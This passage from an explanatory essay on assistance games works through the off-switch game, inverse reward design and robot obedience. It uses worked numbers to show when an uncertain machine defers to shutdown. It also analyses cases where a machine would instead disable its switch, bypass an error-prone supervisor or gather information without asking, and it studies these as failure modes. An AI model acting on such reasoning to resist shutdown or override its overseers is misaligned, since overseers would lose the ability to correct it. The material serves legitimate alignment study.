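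Averaging the reward would remove the robot's reason to ask. After one gesture, coffee has an average value of 0.28 and tea −4.28. A robot with those two numbers as its fixed objective would serve coffee without asking, because the answer could not change either number and asking would reduce its reward by 0.1. The uncertain robot expects to gain about 0.62 by asking. An engineer could add a bonus for asking to the fixed objective, but would then have to set the right bonus for every situation, while the uncertain robot calculates the value of a question from what it already believes.

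The example assumes that the gestures are independent evidence and that the robot cannot wait for more of them. If the owner keeps reaching towards the coffee tin because the biscuits are behind it, three gestures provide little more evidence than one, and the robot will be far too confident.

Learning also gives a machine reason to keep its options open when it has nobody to ask. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares two assistants that are unsure which gem the player wants in a puzzle game with doors, keys and gems. One pursues a goal picked at random, in proportion to its probability. The other chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across the likely goals, calculated as if it would know the true goal from the next step on. When the quickest route to the most likely gem would have put another likely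 gem out of reach, the second assistant kept both reachable. But its advantage depended on sound inference, and in one problem where the inferred goals were wrong, it failed while the random method sometimes helped.

The same logic applies to a person who reaches for the off switch, since that gesture is also evidence about θ.

### Why not copy people, or learn the reward first?

Imitation is the simplest alternative to assistance games for learning from human behaviour, but a good helper often needs to do something that the person is not doing. In the office-supplies example, the person can make only two items, so a robot that copied the person's output would waste most of its ability. *AssistanceZero* (2025) similarly criticises autocomplete tools for programmers, such as Copilot, for predicting what users would do next instead of complementing it.

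Another plan is to infer the reward function from people's behaviour and then optimise it. This lets the machine use abilities people lack, but it recreates the standard model as soon as the learning stops. Shah and colleagues compared this plan with assistance in "Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning", which Shah discussed on TalkRL. They describe a reward-learning system as two modules, one that estimates what people want and another that acts on the estimate. An assistance system does both jobs together, so it can plan its actions around what it expects to learn.

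Shah's example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at the office. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry, and the robot cannot reach her, but all three pies have the same crust. An assistive robot can make the crust, ask Alice about the filling when she comes home, and then finish the pie. The two-module system cannot form this plan because neither its acting module nor its learning module can both bake and ask questions.

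Learning preferences and planning actions together also helps the robot decide what to ask. A module that only learns Alice's reward function might ask when she usually eats dinner, what colour she would paint the house, and where she would like to hide if Martians landed, since all of these questions are about her preferences. A robot that also plans its own actions can tell that the Martian question is very unlikely to affect anything it does, and can postpone it until it becomes relevant.

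The robot can also learn from a task while helping with it. If it sees someone collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl and the egg beater straight away. A reward-learning system would typically watch someone make the whole pie before helping with the next one.

Reward learning is a special case of assistance in which all communication happens before any action. Shah and colleagues also considered a compromise that alternates between ten steps of learning and ten of acting. They concluded that it does not solve the problem, because neither module accounts for what the other will do.

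These arguments concern ideal behaviour. Shah says the paper is about whether the best possible assistant would act as people want, not how to build one. An ideal assistant would have to track the probability of every reward function Alice might have, which takes far too much computation for most real tasks. Shah also distinguishes how a system behaves from how developers train it. Training on human feedback could in principle produce a system that behaves like an assistant in this sense, so the comparison is not an argument against any particular training method.

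### Why the human has reason to teach

Since the players share a reward, the human benefits from anything that helps the machine learn θ. The human therefore has an incentive to teach, without a separate rule requiring it.

The office-supplies example shows how strong the incentive can be. The person goes first and makes two items, and the robot then makes its batch alone. Suppose θ is 0.49, so that staples are slightly more valuable than paperclips. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two staples will infer a clear preference and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If it sees one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. The person therefore gains 4.1 in the second round by giving up 0.02 in the first.

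Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), while a mixed pair followed by a mixed batch is always worth 51. These totals are equal when θ is 41/92, about 0.446, and the same calculation for paperclips gives 51/92, about 0.554. The person should signal by making one of each when θ is between those values. Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation where a demonstrator steered a robot around a grid whose squares carried different rewards. The robot inferred the rewards from the route and then acted alone. A demonstrator that collected as much reward as possible went to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned where that area was and little else. A demonstrator that chose its route to teach the robot also visited other good areas, and the robot then performed consistently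 better across 500 randomly chosen sets of rewards. The demonstrators were algorithms, so the experiment does not show that people teach this way.

If people do teach, the machine should interpret their actions as teaching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives a simple case where failing to do so leaves the human powerless. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two four-block shapes, and only the person knows which. Two blocks are already stacked. The next block can go on top or at the side if the goal is an L, but it has to go at the side if the goal is the other shape.

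Now suppose the person wants the other shape and places a block at the side. A robot that assumes people act as if they were alone takes this as weak evidence, since someone building an L would make the same move half the time. If b is the prior probability of the other shape, the posterior is b / (b + ½(1 − b)), or 2b/(1 + b). From a prior of 0.25 it rises only to 0.4, still below one half, so the robot finishes the L. Placing a block on top would only strengthen the robot's mistaken belief. Whenever b starts below one third, the person has no move that prevents the wrong result.

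A robot that expects to be taught takes its reasoning one step further. It infers that someone who wanted an L would have put the block on top, because that move fits no other goal. A block at the side must therefore mean the other shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that a single round of such reasoning is enough to reach an optimal pair of policies in games where, roughly, each goal can have an action that clearly signals it.

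The danger is that the person may not be teaching. If someone who wants an L puts a block at the side without thinking about the robot, the pragmatic robot will build the wrong shape, although the more literal robot would have built the right one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that, even when its model of the human is inaccurate, the pragmatic robot responds more to what people do and so gives them more control over the outcome. This helps people who have learned how the robot interprets them, but a first-time user may not know that the robot treats their actions as signals.

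Other work confirms that both the benefits and the risks can be large. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies people who are still finding out what they like. It shows that how easily a robot can help them depends on how much it can learn from their choices, so people who do better alone are not always easier to help. But *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that strategies which use choices purely as signals can do arbitrarily badly if the robot misinterprets those choices. The optimal pair of policies in an assistance game assumes that the players coordinated perfectly beforehand, which a company cannot arrange with millions of customers. The players could instead learn to work together over many rounds, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan,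 Bedaywi and colleagues) gives the first provably efficient algorithms for doing so.

### Reading a stated objective as evidence

People also tell machines what they want by writing reward functions, which the standard model treats as final. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) interprets the written reward function like any other human behaviour. Hadfield-Menell said on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021) that he considers this method an example of an assistance game.

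The method resembles the way people understand ordinary speech. Anyone who hears that some of the apples are red will usually assume that some are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. To interpret a reward function in this way, a robot needs to know the situation that its designer had in mind. The central assumption is that designers tend to choose reward functions that produce good behaviour in the environment they are designing for:

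P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over the true reward. If two possible true rewards assign the same values to everything in the training environment, the written reward provides no evidence for one over the other, so the robot stays uncertain about exactly the things the designer had no occasion to consider.

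In the paper's main example, a designer named Alice builds a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. Alice expects only grass and dirt, so her reward function doesn't properly account for lava. A robot that takes the function literally may drive through lava to save time. A robot using inverse reward design can infer that Alice would have written the same function whether or not lava was dangerous, because there was no lava where she tested it.

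Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this on grids. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and lava, which was absent from training, covered 5 per cent of each test map. In the simplest version, the robot had a sensor reading that identified lava. In a harder version, it had only 50 numbers for each square, and the designer had fitted a reward function to samples of dirt, grass and target squares. In both versions, robots using inverse reward design entered the lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. All the robots did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

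The same method helped when a written reward relied on a measurement that stopped being reliable. In training, two sensors always gave matching readings of the terrain. In the test, some lava squares registered as grass on one sensor and as the target on the other. A literal robot could end up on those squares if its reward relied on the wrong sensor. The uncertain robot went to a target that both sensors identified as one.

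Inference alone does not produce this caution, because a robot that maximises its average reward acts as if the average were certain. Suppose that crossing a patch of lava saves time worth 2, going round is worth 0, and the lava itself is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10. Crossing has an average value of 2, so the robot crosses, and half the time it ends up with −8. In the experiments, the robot avoided this by planning for the worst reward function in a sample from its posterior, and a robot that plans this way goes round the lava.

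Planning for the worst also has drawbacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. Its choices also depend on where the designer sets the zero point of the reward scale, which makes no difference to a robot that maximises the average reward. The researchers tried several reference points and got the best results by comparing each route with typical behaviour in training, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training maps.

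They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would make better use of the uncertainty, and the lava example supports this. Suppose asking a question reduces the total reward by 0.1. The robot can then cross when the answer is good, for a total of 12 before that reduction, and go round when it is bad, for a total of 0. Asking is therefore worth ½ × 12 + ½ × 0 − 0.1 = 5.9, well above the alternatives. Two papers from 2018 also gather more evidence from designers. *Active Inverse Reward Design* has the designer choose between candidate reward functions. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* lets the designer write a separate reward function for each of several environments and combines them as separate observations, so the designer doesn't have to find one formula that works everywhere.

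Inverse reward design still requires the robot to consider the true reward, or something close to it, as a possibility. In the 2017 experiments, the robot considered only weighted sums of measured features. If it had identified terrain by colour values, perhaps no such sum would have described what Alice wanted. The model also assumes that a designer's mistakes are random and independent. Real designers may repeat the same kind of mistake, and a robot that expects random errors would take the repetition as a sign that they meant it.

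## Why would an uncertain machine accept being switched off?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the idea that a person reaching for the off switch is evidence about that person's preferences. The model has one round and takes a few lines of algebra to solve. Russell has called the off switch "really the core of the problem of control for intelligent systems". Neth (2025) quotes this remark in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, a critique of the model.

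### The three moves

Suppose a software assistant is considering whether to delete some old files to free up space on its owner's computer. Compared with doing nothing, deleting them would be worth U to the owner, and U is negative if she still needs them. She knows U, but the assistant has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The assistant moves first and has three options:

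1. *Act.* It deletes the files without giving the owner a chance to intervene. Disabling the off switch is one way to do this, but anything that bypasses her counts.
2. *Switch itself off.* Nothing happens to the files.
3. *Wait.* It announces what it would like to do and leaves the decision to the owner, who either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

| Machine's move | Result if the human would switch it off | Result if the human would let it act |
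|---|---|---|
| Act | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 0 | U |

Both players receive the same payoff, so this is a small assistance game. Hadfield-Menell presents it in the 2021 thesis as the second of two rounds. In the first, the human gives the machine some information, perhaps an incomplete written objective, and the machine starts the second with whatever uncertainty remains. Hadfield-Menell also explains why the machine needs the option of switching itself off. Without that option, a designer could get a machine to leave the switch alone by making shutdown its goal and letting only the human press the switch. Such a machine would accept shutdown but have no incentive to do its job.

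Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a simple model of many complicated situations. At the extreme, the two players could represent the human race and all AI systems. The game makes the simplifying assumption that a machine that waits always does what it announced, so the game cannot represent a machine that asks permission for one thing and then does another.

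### Why a fixed objective gives the wrong incentive

A standard-model machine assigns one value to acting and another to being off. Suppose these are 5 and 0, and the machine expects its owner to press the switch 30 per cent of the time. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, while disabling it is worth 5, so the machine would disable it. If the designer tries to fix this by raising the reward for being off to 8, leaving the switch alone becomes worth 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 5 = 5.9, but the machine can now get 8 by switching itself off immediately.

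No choice of numbers makes deferring to the owner the best option, because a weighted average of two numbers is never larger than the larger one. In their slides *The Off Switch*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues call the first machine incorrigible and the second non-functional. A *corrigible* machine tolerates or helps with correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. People build an off switch because they do not know in advance whether they will want to use it, but with a fixed reward function they must decide when they design the machine.

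The slides consider some ways to avoid this. A designer could penalise the machine for switching itself off, but would then have to list every action that deserves a penalty. A machine that believed shutdowns happened exactly when they should would leave the switch alone, but that belief is false if people make mistakes. A third method makes the two rewards equal, so that the machine is indifferent to shutdown. It has no reason to disable the switch, but also no reason to keep it working.

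### When waiting is the best move

Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets the machine act when the action is worth U. If the machine waits, it gets U with that probability and 0 otherwise, so waiting has an expected value of E[π(U)U], where E stands for the average over the machine's beliefs. Its best alternative is to act, worth E[U], or to switch itself off, worth 0. The incentive to wait is the difference:

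Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

The machine should wait if Δ is positive. Theorem 1 of the paper assumes a rational human, who lets the machine act if U is zero or more and switches it off if U is negative. Under this assumption, Δ is never negative, and it is positive if the machine assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

A machine that waits for a rational human to decide gets U when U is positive and 0 when U is negative. This is the larger of U and 0, so for every value of U, waiting is at least as good as acting and at least as good as switching off. Waiting is therefore also at least as good on average, so Δ cannot be negative.

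For the second part, compare waiting with each alternative in turn. Waiting beats acting by the losses that the human prevents, which come to P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0], the probability of a loss times its average size. It beats switching off by the gains that the human allows, or P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0]. Δ is the smaller of these two amounts:

Δ = min{ P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] }

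If both signs of U have some probability, both amounts are positive, and so is Δ.

Suppose the assistant's estimate gives an 80 per cent chance that deleting the files is worth +10 and a 20 per cent chance that it is worth −20. Acting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and switching off is worth 0. If the assistant waits, the owner allows the good deletion and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Δ is therefore 8 − 4 = 4, which equals the expected loss that the owner prevents, 0.2 × 20.

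If the owner does press the switch, the probability the assistant assigns to her needing the files rises from 20 per cent to 100 per cent, and the expected value of deleting them falls from 4 to −20. The assistant's own objective then favours not deleting them.

The next table keeps the same two outcomes and varies how confident the assistant is that deletion is good.

| Probability that U is +10 | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Δ |
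|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −14 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | −5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.667 | 0 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The incentive is strongest when acting and switching off look equally good to the assistant, and it shrinks as the assistant becomes more certain that one is better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave the machine a bell-curve distribution over U. The incentive, Δ, grew as the curve widened, fell as its centre moved away from zero in either direction, and approached zero as the curve narrowed to a point.

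In Russell's example, a robot is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As Neth describes it, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her by the robot's estimate, with every value equally likely. Booking outright is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks first, Alice agrees 60 per cent of the time, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. Neth adds a more confident robot, whose range is −10 to 90. For this robot, booking outright is worth 40 on average and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so it still asks, but the expected gain is only 0.5.

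Theorem 1 guarantees only that Δ is not negative, so Δ may be small. In the game, waiting does not reduce the value of the result. If interrupting Alice reduced that value by 1, the first robot would still ask, but the confident one would book the room without asking.

### The switch as a source of information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their reasoning as exactly analogous to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never has a negative expected value. The statistician I. J. Good published a well-known proof in 1967. Suppose someone can choose among several actions f, either now or after learning which of several pieces of evidence E is true. Good's theorem is that

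Σ_E P(E) × max_f E[f | E] ≥ max_f E[f]

The right-hand side is the value of choosing the best action now. The left-hand side is the value of seeing the evidence first and then choosing the best action, averaged over what the evidence might be. In the file example, the evidence is the owner's "yes" or "no". The best action is worth 10 after a "yes", which has probability 0.8, and 0 after a "no". Learning first is therefore worth 8, compared with 4 for choosing now, and the difference is Δ again.

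The analogy is close, but Neth points out that deferring differs from learning before choosing. An assistant that merely learned the owner's answer could hear "no" and delete the files anyway, whereas one that defers gives up that option. If the owner is rational, the assistant loses nothing by giving it up, since it would never want to use it. If her answer might be wrong, the assistant can lose something by deferring, and a confident machine may do better by not asking.

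Neth also questions whether AI systems would meet the conditions of Good's theorem. The theorem assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Exact updating takes too much computation to be practical in large problems. Designers might also prefer decision rules that give extra weight to the worst case, and an agent with such a rule sometimes turns down free information because it could be misled.

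These doubts weaken Theorem 1 less than they weaken the general claim that machines will value learning. With a rational human, waiting is at least as good as the alternatives for every possible value of U, so even a machine that gives extra weight to the worst case has no reason to avoid waiting. If the switch cuts the power directly, the shutdown does not depend on the machine updating its beliefs correctly. Neth's conditions matter more when people's answers are unreliable, or when the machine has to interpret an answer and then choose what to do.

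### Why the human's judgement matters

The machine has a reason to wait only because the human's decision depends on what the action is worth. Suppose the owner of the computer lets the assistant delete files 80 per cent of the time, but decides at random, regardless of whether she needs them. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, less than the 4 that the assistant expects from acting. The rational owner also stopped the assistant one time in five, but waiting for her decision was worth 8 because she stopped it when she needed the files.

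The general rule follows from the definition of covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together:

E[π(U)U] = E[π(U)] × E[U] + Cov(π(U), U)

The first term on the right is the value of waiting if the human pressed the switch at random with the same overall frequency. In the example it is 3.2, and the covariance adds the other 4.8 when the owner is rational. If the human's choice is independent of U, the covariance is zero and waiting is never worth more than the better of acting and switching off. To the machine, such a human is like a random power cut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that earlier work on shutdown in effect treated the human this way, and that this is why it could at best make the machine indifferent to being switched off.

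Corollary 1 deals with a machine that is certain of U. If it is certain that U is positive, then Δ = −U × (1 − π(U)), which is negative unless the human is sure to let it act. If it is certain that U is negative, then Δ = U × π(U), which is negative unless the human is sure to switch it off. Waiting is therefore optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. Even a small chance of error changes the machine's choice. An assistant that is certain deletion is worth 10, and thinks its owner will block it by mistake 1 per cent of the time, expects 9.9 from waiting and 10 from bypassing her.

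Even with a perfect human, a machine that is certain is only indifferent between leaving the switch working and disabling it. Δ is zero, as in the last row of the table above, so any small advantage from disabling the switch would be enough for the machine to do it. The machine's certainty may also be unjustified. An assistant that has wrongly ruled out that the owner needs the files will treat her attempt to switch it off as a mistake.

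*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports the corollary in a setting closer to machine learning. The human sends the machine a signal about their preferences, and the machine uses a learned model to estimate the human's utilities. The machine never disables its off switch if the human is fully rational, but if the human's rationality is limited, it leaves the switch alone only when it is uncertain. The paper concludes that developers should avoid learning methods that do not account for their own uncertainty.

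In these games, only uncertainty about human preferences gives the machine a reason to accept being switched off. But a designer could change the objective or the game, so the results do not show that every safe design must include this uncertainty.

### How uncertain should the machine be?

Even if uncertainty makes a machine defer, making it as uncertain as possible would make it useless, because it would know nothing about people's preferences. Suppose an assistant can do one of ten jobs for its owner, who wants exactly one of them done. That job is worth 10 and each of the others −20. She has given a hint that identifies the right job 80 per cent of the time. If the assistant proposes the job the hint suggests and waits for her answer, the expected result is 8, since she rejects a wrong proposal.

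Now suppose the designer programs the assistant to ignore the hint. It will not act without asking, because a job picked at random has an expected value of 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 20 = −17. But its proposal will be right only one time in ten, so the expected result of asking falls from 8 to 1. That result would be 5 with two possible jobs and 0.1 with a hundred. The more options the assistant has, the more it needs to know to make a proposal worth accepting.

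Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this trade-off in simulations where a designer programs a robot for a customer the designer has never met. The designer knows how U varies across customers from something like market research, and the customer gives the robot a noisy indication of their own U. The designer can make the robot more uncertain than it should be by programming it to treat this indication as noisier than it is.

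The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the true posterior. Adding more uncertainty further strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful. When the robot had more actions to choose from, the same minimum incentive came with a larger loss of usefulness. The researchers conclude that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective, and that incentives for oversight will probably be harder to create as a machine's decisions become more complex. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which generalises the model, describes a similar trade-off.

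For an overconfident machine, more uncertainty improves both safety and usefulness. The two conflict only when the designer wants a stronger incentive to defer than accurate uncertainty provides, because the extra incentive makes the machine less useful. The right level of uncertainty is easy to find in the simulations because their designer already knows how customers' preferences vary. For a new product, or an action nobody has taken before, a designer may have little basis for deciding how uncertain the machine should be.

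### Other ways to learn

The machine's only source of information in the game is the human's decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this as an important limitation. A machine with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide whether to act.

Suppose asking the owner about her files delays the result and reduces its value by 0.5. The assistant could instead search her email, which would reduce the value by 0.1, and find out for certain whether she needs them. Asking is worth 8 − 0.5 = 7.5, but searching and then deciding alone is worth 8 − 0.1 = 7.9. If she might switch the assistant off before it finished the search, it would also have a reason to disable the switch first.

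The owner loses nothing in this example, because the search gives the right answer and saves her some trouble. But she loses if the assistant is wrong about how reliable its source is. An old email saying she has finished a project might lead it to delete files she has since started using again, without giving her a chance to object. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes deference as "hostage to the information architecture as well as to calibration", meaning that whether a machine defers depends on what else it can find out, as well as on how accurate its uncertainty is. This is a serious qualification for software agents that can read their users' messages and search the web.

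A machine could also try to influence the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left this for later work, though they expected the close link with the value of information to remove any incentive to mislead people about their own preferences. Neth is more worried, because Good's theorem assumes that learning does not change the utilities. A robot's proposal might change what Alice likes, which might give the robot an incentive to make her preferences easier to satisfy. The off-switch game rules this out by fixing U before the machine moves.

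Corrigibility also requires more than leaving an off switch alone. Soares and colleagues, whose definition Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite in their slides, say a corrigible system must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and it must preserve the programmers' ability to shut it down even as it modifies itself or builds new subsystems. A machine that defers in a single round of the off-switch game could still fail any of these requirements.

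## What if the human makes mistakes or knows less than the machine?

Theorem 1 assumes a human who always makes the right decision. Take the assistant that thinks deleting some files has an 80 per cent chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20, and suppose that she now gives the wrong answer with probability e. She allows a good deletion with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

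0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

Acting without asking is still worth 4, so the assistant should wait if e is below one third and bypass the owner if e is above it. It tolerates this many mistakes only because it is fairly unsure that deletion is good. If it were 95 per cent confident, it would bypass an owner who erred more than about 9.5 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent confidence, the limit would be 0.2 per cent.

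A machine is sometimes right to bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and a toddler could not tell whether something was wrong with its driving, so it would be irresponsible to offer the child a big red off switch. But a car overconfident in its own judgement would treat a competent adult the same way.

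### Mistakes that become rarer as the stakes rise

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a noisily rational human, who lets the machine act with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/τ))

Here τ is the amount of noise in the human's decisions. She is almost always right when τ is close to zero and chooses almost at random when it is very large. With τ = 10, the owner of the files allows a deletion worth +10 about 73 per cent of the time and one worth −20 about 12 per cent of the time. Waiting for her decision is then worth about 5.4, which is still better than acting.

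Theorem 2 gives the incentive to wait, Δ, when the machine's beliefs about U form a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

- σ² is the variance of the machine's beliefs, so it measures how uncertain the machine is.
- π′ is the slope of π, or how much more likely the human is to allow an action that is worth slightly more. E[π′] averages this over the machine's beliefs. For a noisily rational human it equals E[π(1 − π)]/τ, which is small if she is very noisy and also if she nearly always gives the same answer.
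- |μ| is the size of the machine's average estimate of U, ignoring its sign.
- Pr(C) is the probability of a correction, meaning that the human overrides the machine's best guess. If μ is positive, she does this by pressing the switch. If μ is negative, she does it by letting the machine act.

The machine gains σ²E[π′] because the human's decision depends on U. When U follows a bell curve, this product equals the covariance between π(U) and U. The machine would lose |μ|Pr(C) if corrections came at random, regardless of U. If E[π′] is negative, the human is on average more likely to press the switch when the action is better, so waiting cannot be the best move.

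A bell curve with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 12 has the same average and spread as the beliefs in the file example. The arithmetic is easiest if the owner estimates U with a random error that follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, and allows the deletion when her estimate is positive. Theorem 2 also applies to her.

| Spread of her error, s | Gain from information, σ²E[π′] | Loss from random correction, \|μ\|Pr(C) | Δ |
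|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.53 | 1.48 | 3.05 |
| 10 | 3.56 | 1.60 | 1.96 |
| 20 | 2.43 | 1.73 | 0.70 |
| 40 | 1.37 | 1.85 | −0.48 |

The assistant stops deferring when s reaches about 29. A more certain assistant stops at a much lower s. If the owner's s is 10, reducing σ from 12 to 3 lowers Δ from 1.96 to −1.08.

### Any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes

Real beliefs need not form a bell curve, and real mistakes need not follow a neat formula. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, by Wängberg and colleagues, drops both of these assumptions along with Theorem 1's rational human. It shows that five numbers settle what the machine should do:

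- p, the probability that U is zero or more
- g, the average gain in those cases
- l, the average size of the loss when U is negative
- a, the probability that the human wrongly blocks a good action
- b, the probability that the human wrongly allows a bad one

Waiting is then worth

p(1 − a)g − (1 − p)bl

(The printed theorem has the probability that the human is right in the last term, but the proof uses the probability that the human is wrong.) Acting is worth pg − (1 − p)l, so the machine should act rather than wait if

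pag > (1 − p)(1 − b)l

The left side is the gain the human would block by wrongly saying no, and the right side is the loss the human would prevent by rightly saying no. The machine therefore prefers acting to waiting exactly when it would still act after the human said no.

Wrongly blocking an action and wrongly approving one affect the assistant's choice differently. Suppose a careful owner blocks every bad deletion of her files, but also 60 per cent of the good ones. Waiting for her is worth 3.2 and acting without her is worth 4, so the assistant bypasses her. If she approves everything without looking, waiting is also worth 4, and the assistant has no reason to bypass her. This is awkward for safety, because a conscientious supervisor will often say no when in doubt, which gives a confident machine the most reason to avoid her.

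In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth doubts that every machine would value information, and argues that even one that does may not be certain it will learn people's actual preferences. This drops the assumption that the human's answer reveals whether U is positive. Neth's example of two hotel-booking robots shows that even slight doubt about Alice's answers can be enough to stop a robot from asking her. The less certain robot would ask as long as her error rate was below about 31 per cent, but the more confident one would stop at 1.2 per cent.

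In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) is more hopeful about the cases that matter most. Thorstad argues that a request to shut down is a credible warning of catastrophe, especially if people can say how worried they are, and that a machine should raise its estimate of the danger in response. Suppose an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster worth −10,000 and is otherwise worth 10, for an expected value of 9. If supervisors are wrong 5 per cent of the time, a request to stop raises the probability of disaster to about 0.19 per cent and lowers the expected value to −9, so the machine should stop. But if they are wrong 20 per cent of the time, the probability rises only to 0.04 per cent and the expected value is still 6. Thorstad's argument therefore depends on supervisors rarely raising false alarms.

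### Where the machine's uncertainty comes from

The models so far give the machine its beliefs about U instead of having it learn them. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon object to this in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. They also object that Wängberg and colleagues treat a human who makes a mistake as someone trying to minimise their own utility. That is an odd picture of a person, but it does not affect the arithmetic, because when there are only two options, failing to choose the better one means choosing the worse one. The lack of learning is the more serious problem, because a machine that learns about preferences from people's choices inherits the mistakes in those choices.

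In this version, the human first sends the machine a set of choices. In the paper's example, a cook compares risottos made with different amounts of butter and prefers 6.5 units to 3.5, 7 to 5, and so on. The machine considers many possible curves relating butter to taste and keeps those that fit the comparisons. Eight comparisons leave a wide range of curves, and thirty leave a much narrower one. The machine then proposes a new recipe to replace the cook's current favourite, and can make it, ask first, or do nothing.

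This model drops the original theorem's assumptions that the machine's uncertainty is given in advance and that the human is perfectly rational. The cook is noisily rational because she can't always tell similar dishes apart. Benavoli and colleagues also consider a cook who declines to rank some recipes because she cannot tell them apart or because she cares about several things at once. They show that the human has no incentive to lie about her preferences.

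If the cook is less discerning, her comparisons are poorer evidence of her tastes, so the machine is left more uncertain about them and has more reason to ask her about the new recipe. But she is also a poorer judge of that recipe, which weakens the incentive to ask.

### What obedience costs

If people make mistakes, a machine that always obeys them will repeat those mistakes. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study how much better a machine could do. Their model drops the assumptions that the human is rational and that there is only one decision. At each step, a human orders a robot to do something, and the robot decides whether to comply. The robot uses all the orders it has received to estimate what the human wants, and takes the action that looks best by that estimate. They compare this robot with one that follows every order.

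Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that has a correct model of the human and makes the best use of it does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys. The two behave identically only if the human is perfectly rational. In the long run, the first robot learns what the human wants and follows an order only when it is the best one available. If the human gave the best order 70 per cent of the time, the robot would eventually ignore the other 30 per cent. The less rational the human is, the more the robot can eventually gain by using its own judgement, but the longer it takes to learn, because the orders are less reliable evidence of what the human wants.

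The result changes if the robot's model lacks a feature that matters to the human. Suppose a car judges routes only by time and cost, and can choose among a fast and cheap route, a slow and expensive one, and one in between. The owner orders the middle route because the others go through a tunnel and she is afraid of tunnels. The middle route is not the best under any weighting of time and cost, so the car treats her order as a mistake and takes another route, no matter how often she repeats it.

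In simulations with ten possible actions and ten relevant features, robots that lacked some of the features were less obedient than they should have been, and could do worse than a robot that obeyed blindly. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary but still did better than that robot. Designers who are unsure what people care about should therefore give a robot too many features rather than too few.

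A robot can learn a human's preferences by *maximum likelihood*, which means picking the preferences that would make the human's orders most probable, without using a prior. Milli and colleagues show that, within generous limits on how strong those preferences can be, such a robot will follow the first order it receives if any preferences in its model would make that order the best choice. Its actions also stay the same if it misjudges how error-prone the human is. The theoretically optimal robot has neither property, so a robot that only approximates it may be safer.

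This willingness to follow first orders provides a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether it would have followed each one had it come first. If the answer is often no, its model probably lacks something, and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, robots using this test did better than ordinary ones when features were missing and equally well when none were. But the test can detect only gaps that show up in those first orders, so ten trips in ordinary weather would not reveal that the car's model leaves out ice.

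Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now should "err on the side of obedience". This is sensible advice, although it means designers would restrain the machine's calculation of what is best for the human, rather than rely on that calculation to make the machine defer.

### When the machine has private information

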